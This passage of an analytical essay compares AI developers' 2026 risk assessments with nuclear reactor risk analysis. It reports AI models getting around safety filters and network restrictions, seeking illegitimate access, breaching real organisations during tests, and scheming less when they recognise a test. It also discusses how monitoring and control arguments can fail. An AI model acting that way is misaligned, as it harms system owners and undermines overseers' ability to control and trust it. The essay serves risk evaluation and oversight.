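Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in a February 2026 report. By then, it had widened its definition of the threat to include innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March.

In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the text to say that staff had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader who missed the correction would have put too much trust in the monitoring.

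Later risk assessments relied more on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, puts the risk from misalignment at "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated "very low". Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating because it was no more capable overall, showed no new worrying tendencies, and any improvement in its ability to act covertly was too small to change the assessment.

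Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5 caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions. More rarely, the model tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single responses from the model), or fewer than 100 per million. This rate is the only figure for the anomalies in the company's summary of the case. It measures how often monitoring noticed misbehaviour and, like a count of leaking nozzles, does not give the chance of a serious accident.

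Anthropic tolerated the attempts because the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own, and because monitoring had found no malicious actions or evasion of oversight. The claim about oversight depends on a narrow definition, since many people would count getting around a safety filter as evasion. The distinction between the user's task and the model's own goal helps predict what the model will do next, but it matters less to the owner of a system the model enters without permission.

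thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a longer form of the rating: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". A comparison with the previous model can't show how far the risk has risen over several releases, so this addition is useful. It still leaves readers to guess whether the increase was 10 per cent or tenfold.

### From "very low" to "low"

Three weeks later Anthropic raised its rating. Its risk report of 14 August 2026 covered Mythos 5, its most capable released model, and an internal model that it called Model 2. By then the company had structured its argument much like a PRA. It divided misalignment into three kinds and, for each, considered how likely it was to exist, how much harm it could do, and how likely the safeguards were to fail, using words where a PRA would use numbers.

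| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Likelihood that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low, taken together with the expected harm | (see left) | Low |

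Anthropic's argument is most exposed to the possibility of a severe and general fault that nobody has detected. The company had only modest confidence that its safeguards would contain such a fault, and it relied on one being very unlikely. That judgement depended on the belief that its models could not hide much, because otherwise the absence of warning signs would be weak evidence that no fault existed.

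Known misalignment had meanwhile become more serious. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. The incident made Anthropic less confident in its earlier argument that severe, general misalignment would be easy to spot and was unlikely unless someone deliberately trained a model to have it. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

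These disclosures weakened the comparison behind the Opus 5 rating. Anthropic had reassured readers six days earlier that Opus 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Mythos 5, but a low rate of anomalies in everyday use had not ruled out breaches of real organisations in unusual conditions.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. Senior staff had argued on both sides. A reader can't tell how much more risk "low" represents, but raising the rating was sensible, because a surprise that casts doubt on an argument should change the conclusion even if nobody has yet found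 the faulty step.

The Next Web also reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, review the draft. The review took 24 minutes and drew on internal messages, documents and code. It called one section more reassuring than the evidence allowed and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They may well be right, but a review by a model under assessment is a poor substitute for one like METR's. A trust with the power to demand an outside audit of the report had not asked for one.

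### Filters that were not running

According to the same report, Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not cover conversations on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, and nothing flagged there reached a reviewer.

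Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clear misuse.

This concerns misuse by people, not misalignment, but it matters for every argument that relies on safeguards. Anthropic's February report rated the risk as "very low" without considering these platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected the rating to "low". The error resembles the NRC's mistake about the dedicated operator at Davis-Besse, since both arguments relied on a protection that was not fully in place. Anthropic rightly concluded that other gaps of the same kind had become more likely.

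### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September on an argument that relied mainly on control. In August, it had announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level, so the company could not argue that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The rating describes what a model can do and does not estimate how likely harm is. OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers and, two days after the paper's publication, began gradually releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

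A control argument does not establish what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Suppose testers switched off the filters in a simulation, and in three of ten runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked.

Such a result would measure what happens if the control argument fails, so it would have roughly the role of a conditional core damage probability (CCDP). It would not show how often the released version attacks outsiders. It would also raise a doubt about the control argument itself, because refusing dangerous requests protects against people who make them, but it is less clear how much it protects against an attack that no one requested.

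Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's latest assessment, in the model's system card, rates the alignment risk as "low", again without giving a probability.

### Decisions not to go ahead

Developers have also held models back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had disclosed the same general kind of anomaly in Opus 5 but still released the model. The companies may have decided differently because the anomaly was more frequent in GPT-6.1 Astra or because that model could do more damage, but outsiders cannot check this without published rates for both models.

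Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company is not slowing its development in general. Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. A company may withhold a model for many reasons, so the decision is weak evidence of caution.

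Withholding a model from the public is also a less complete measure than shutting down a reactor. In the pilot report, Anthropic estimated that a substantial share of the sabotage risk came from use inside the company, where models get the widest access earliest. That risk remains unless the developer also restricts its own use.

Developers went further during the summer by pausing some training and testing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

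By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause, covering all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither account involves a catastrophe or a risk estimate above a limit. OpenAI acted on the anomalies themselves, as the NRC's dissenting staff had wanted to do with the evidence from the six sister plants.

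These decisions were expensive for companies in close competition, which makes them more credible than a statement of good intentions. But the developers made them alone, and mostly after an incident. OpenAI has pledged to resume training once it is confident that additional safeguards are in place, but it has not specified a test result that would meet this condition.

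## Judging a low-probability argument for deploying an AI model

OpenAI stated no test for ending the pause it announced in September 2026, just as the NRC had no written test for shutting down Davis-Besse. The steps for judging a reactor's risk estimate also work for an AI model, but most need different evidence, and there is no official limit to compare the result with.

### The test the argument has to meet

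In older industries, regulators set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 × 10⁻⁴ per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 × 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable.

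AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. These thresholds determine when a developer should act, but they don't measure how likely harm is. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they assessed stated an acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that most observed anomalies suggest.

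The thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the extra harm to expect, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic dropped the hacking category from its policy in February 2026.

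The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, just as the NRC's August 2001 bulletin put it on reactor operators. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must at least fix their criteria in advance, which stops them from becoming more tolerant as a release date approaches.

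The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been. This is a good rule, because the NRC's later estimate for the damaged head at Davis-Besse was 11 times its original figure. However, signatories may express their estimate as a word such as "moderate", which makes the margin hard to measure. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview.

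Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a red result means suspending development or deployment. The zones resemble the three regions in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, but the lab places models in them using test results and threat scenarios instead of a calculated frequency of harm.

Anterola and colleagues come closest to a numerical limit. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the results, and adjust for how widely the model is available. The method is similar to calculating a core damage frequency by adding up the contributions from different initiating events.

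The inputs are far less certain, though. The authors start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if a model were known to raise that by exactly 1 per cent, the estimate of extra harm would be $5 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The authors call their figures for AI's effect illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to give a number. Their third category is the automation of AI research, so none of the three directly covers a model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions.

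| Test | What it measures | Numerical limit on risk? | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Increase in core damage frequency | Yes | The NRC |
| Developers' frameworks | Mostly capabilities | No | Each developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, with risk estimates as an option | Optional | Each developer, in advance |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Test results and threat scenarios | No | The lab |
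| Anterola and colleagues | Extra expected harm per year, for misuse | Proposed, but not yet with reliable inputs | A common minimum for all developers |

AI has no counterpart to a nuclear acceptance guideline, a risk limit that a regulator publishes and applies to every operator.

Without a fixed limit, many developers judge a model by its "marginal risk", the difference from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Small increases can then add up, as short extensions could have done at Davis-Besse. If each of twelve successive models is 10 per cent riskier than the last, the final one is about three times as risky as the model before the first increase, although no single increase looks large. As with a reactor, the remedy is to measure the total increase from a fixed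 starting point.

### What 10,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it never logs in to a system without permission. If the true rate is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. At any higher rate, the developer would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event. If customers then run the model a million times a day, the bound allows

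1,000,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 300 events a day.

The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true rate may be zero. The rule of succession estimates the rate at about 1 × 10⁻⁴, or 100 events a day. To lower the bound to one event a day by testing alone, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs. Lowering it to one event a year would take about 1.1 billion.

An unauthorised login may not cause serious harm, so the argument must also include the chance that such an event does, the counterpart to the conditional core damage probability (CCDP). If that chance were one in 370, as the NRC assumed for ejected nozzles, 300 events a day would cause serious harm on most days. Keeping serious harm to once a century would require a chance of about one in 11 million. A safeguard that seems excellent for a reactor may therefore be far too weak for a model that people use a million times a day.

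### Arguing for a lower rate

A developer that claims fewer than 300 events a day needs evidence beyond the clean runs. It could argue that the tests were harsher than ordinary use. If the tests provoke the behaviour 100 times as often, the bound for ordinary use falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶, or three events a day. But the developer has to show how it derived the factor of 100, which the NRC could not do for its "best estimate" reduction.

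Harsh tests also cover only situations that somebody thought of. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains an odd combination of instructions that always makes the model misbehave. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary runs would miss that combination about 90 per cent of the time, yet the combination would cause ten events a day. Repeating the same tests may add little, as with Anthropic's eleven leak scenarios. If 100 scenarios were each run 100 times, the results could amount to only 100 independent ones, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 3 per cent.

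Monitoring the released model is more promising. Suppose monitoring catches one event in ten and finds none in the first 30 million runs. The bound is then

3 ÷ (30,000,000 × 0.1) = 1 × 10⁻⁶, or one event a day.

At a million runs a day, this takes a month. No reactor operator could collect evidence so quickly. The developer must measure the one-in-ten detection rate, for example by planting known violations. The result applies only while people keep using the model in similar ways. Running the model to collect evidence is a reasonable way to learn about small failures, but not about one that would do irreversible damage the first time.

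### When a model can recognise a test

A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, in which case a clean run is little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Crack inspections don't have this problem, because a crack stays the same size when it is inspected.

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the 10,000 tests and would never misbehave in those, only 1,000 runs are informative, so the bound is ten times as high and allows about 3,000 events a day. If it recognises all but ten, the bound is 26 per cent. The developer usually can't tell how many tests the model recognised, because the recognition may not show in its output.

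In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite this training as having cut scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But OpenAI and Apollo also reported that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and that this recognition reduced the covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. The result is still good evidence that training can change the behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

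Reviewers try to tell these explanations apart by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. How much this helps depends on how often a bad motive would show up in that reasoning. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a bad motive. Finding no sign of one lowers that estimate to about 0.5 per cent if the reasoning would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, but only to 3.6 per cent if the reasoning would reveal it 30 per cent of the time. A developer that trains a model in a way that makes its reasoning less open should therefore give less weight than before to finding no sign of a bad motive.

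OpenAI was right to say that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. The NRC's managers had instead presumed that there was no problem at Davis-Besse until someone proved one. OpenAI's approach is harder to apply to a model's tendencies, because testing can never rule out a rare or hidden one. A developer that waited until testing ruled out every such tendency would never release anything, so it has to decide beforehand how much doubt it will accept.

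Outside testers can help if they have enough access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that testers who see only a model's outputs find fewer of its risks. Under the EU Code, signatories must normally give independent testers free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers' own frameworks included a promise not to interfere with testers' findings.

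Postponing a test is also harder to justify for AI than for a reactor. FirstEnergy had to shut Davis-Besse down to inspect the nozzles, whereas a developer can keep testing a model while customers use it.

### Failures nobody has listed

The NRC left out a form of corrosion that it had described seven years earlier. AI developers face a larger version of this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that nuclear methods have limited use for advanced AI. Analysts can list and bound most of the ways a reactor fails, but they can't do this for a system that people use for almost anything.

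Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others developed PRA for AI, an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment. Assessors start from a standard list covering a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if the system performs well and what could go wrong if it performs badly. They trace paths forward from these features to harm and backward from harm to the features. The assessment produces a set of risk bands with written assumptions instead of a single probability.

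Working from a list of features should reveal more than working from a few familiar scenarios, and recording assumptions lets a reviewer check them. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so their verdict is not independent. Even a good list can miss the circumstances that make a known ability dangerous. Anyone assessing the models that breached real organisations in the summer of 2026 would probably have listed hacking, but might not have listed a badly configured test as the way it would happen.

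Two other proposals do produce probabilities. In one, analysts break selected scenarios into steps, estimate each step with and without AI, and combine the results. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have used this method for nine kinds of cyberattack. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It suits attacks whose later stages depend on the success of earlier ones, and analysts can update it after tests or incidents. Both methods rely heavily on expert judgement where data are missing, and neither can assign a probability to a failure left out of the model.

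Developers need a way to look for such failures. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve at 10 per cent or less for committing to identify new kinds of risk. The EU Code calls for more, including open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour. A written list of exclusions, each with the observation that would undermine it, would be as useful for a model as it would have been for the vessel head.

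### What safety engineers object to

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system explain why it is safe enough for a particular use and support each step with evidence. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since 1965, and several AI developers have adopted the term. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think the AI versions leave out most of what makes a safety case valuable.

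The main objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe because the tests found too little to worry about. Aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made to prevent accidents, not just on the absence of crashes in testing, and they keep revising the safety case until the aircraft retires. An argument written after development can become "paper safety", a document used to approve decisions already made.

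This criticism applies to Davis-Besse too, where the NRC wrote its full justification a year after the decision. But AI developers can only partly supply what the criticism requires. Aircraft engineers know how making a part thicker changes its chance of failure. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Deception and exceeding permissions seem more like tendencies than knowledge. A record of careful training would still help a reviewer, but it can't yet replace tests of the finished model.

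Ziosi and colleagues argue, more basically, that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that a persuasive document about poorly understood risks may make people feel safer than they should. The danger is real, but a developer that writes no argument gives outsiders even less to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues favour the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The organisation responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A reviewer applying ALARP asks what else the developer could have done instead of how small the risk is. The reviewer can often judge this without a reliable probability, for instance by asking why the developer deployed a model before monitoring covered every platform.

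Applying ALARP still requires some idea of the harm, because otherwise nobody can tell when a cost is disproportionate. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost no cost would seem disproportionate. The British nuclear industry applies ALARP below a fixed upper limit on risk. ALARP is a useful addition to such a limit but a poor substitute for it, because without a limit a developer could defend a very high risk on the grounds that reducing it would be expensive.

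### Whether words are more honest than numbers

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the risk in the pilot report, which was a good reason not to publish a single figure. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. People may also trust an invented number simply because they can compare it with a limit.

Risks described only in words can't be combined into a total. Suppose a developer rates each of nine independent routes to disaster as "very low". If that means one in 1,000, the chance that at least one happens is about 0.9 per cent. If it means one in 100, the chance is nearly 9 per cent, which few people would call very low. Verbal ratings are also hard to prove wrong, because after an accident the developer can still maintain that the risk was very low and that it had bad luck.

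Publishing a range avoids much of this. If staff estimates of the risk run from one in 10,000 to one in 50, giving both figures is more honest than saying "very low" or choosing a number in the middle. Readers can then see that the decision depends on whether the higher estimate is right. The EU Code already allows estimates in this form.

Developers can also put numbers on the parts they can measure. Suppose a developer predicts one event per million runs and has shown that its monitoring catches one in ten events. If the model completes 30 million runs in its first month, staff should find about three events in that time. If they find twenty, the estimate was almost certainly too low.

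The same applies to safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a precise numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99 per cent of attempts to get around them. Without one, a reviewer can't judge how much a safeguard should lower the risk estimate. Under the EU Code, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before releasing the model. That report is a natural place to record such predictions so that they can be checked later.

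### Where AI differs from reactors

Analysts of reactor risk can draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation, and even the poorly understood nozzle cracks had appeared at similar plants. A new AI model has no comparable record. Earlier models provide some evidence, but the new one may differ from them in ways that affect the risk. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved by learning from accidents, which is a dangerous method if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

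AI models also change faster than a vessel head, which ages over years. A developer may replace a model within months or give it new tools overnight. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. An estimate made for a model that could only write text is of little use once the same model has access to a company's email. Permission to operate should lapse when the developer makes such a change, even if its end date is months away.

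Many copies of a model run at once, so monitoring can produce evidence quickly, but a fault can also appear in every copy at the same time. The 737 MAX had this problem on a smaller scale, since every aircraft had the same software. An average of one event a day could mean one isolated event each day, or nothing for three years and then a thousand events at once. Safeguards that can handle one event a day may fail completely when a thousand happen together, so an analyst should consider how many copies could fail at the same time as well as how often one fails.

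Developers' main advantage over a reactor operator is that they can change safeguards within days. FirstEnergy could not have replaced a vessel head that quickly, but a developer can add a filter, restrict a tool or withdraw a model from its own servers. If monitoring would reveal a problem quickly, the developer can reasonably count only the risk that builds up before it acts. However, these safeguards are also easy to switch off or leave out by mistake, so someone has to keep checking that they are running. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so its risk argument has to cover everything people might do with the model for as long as copies exist.
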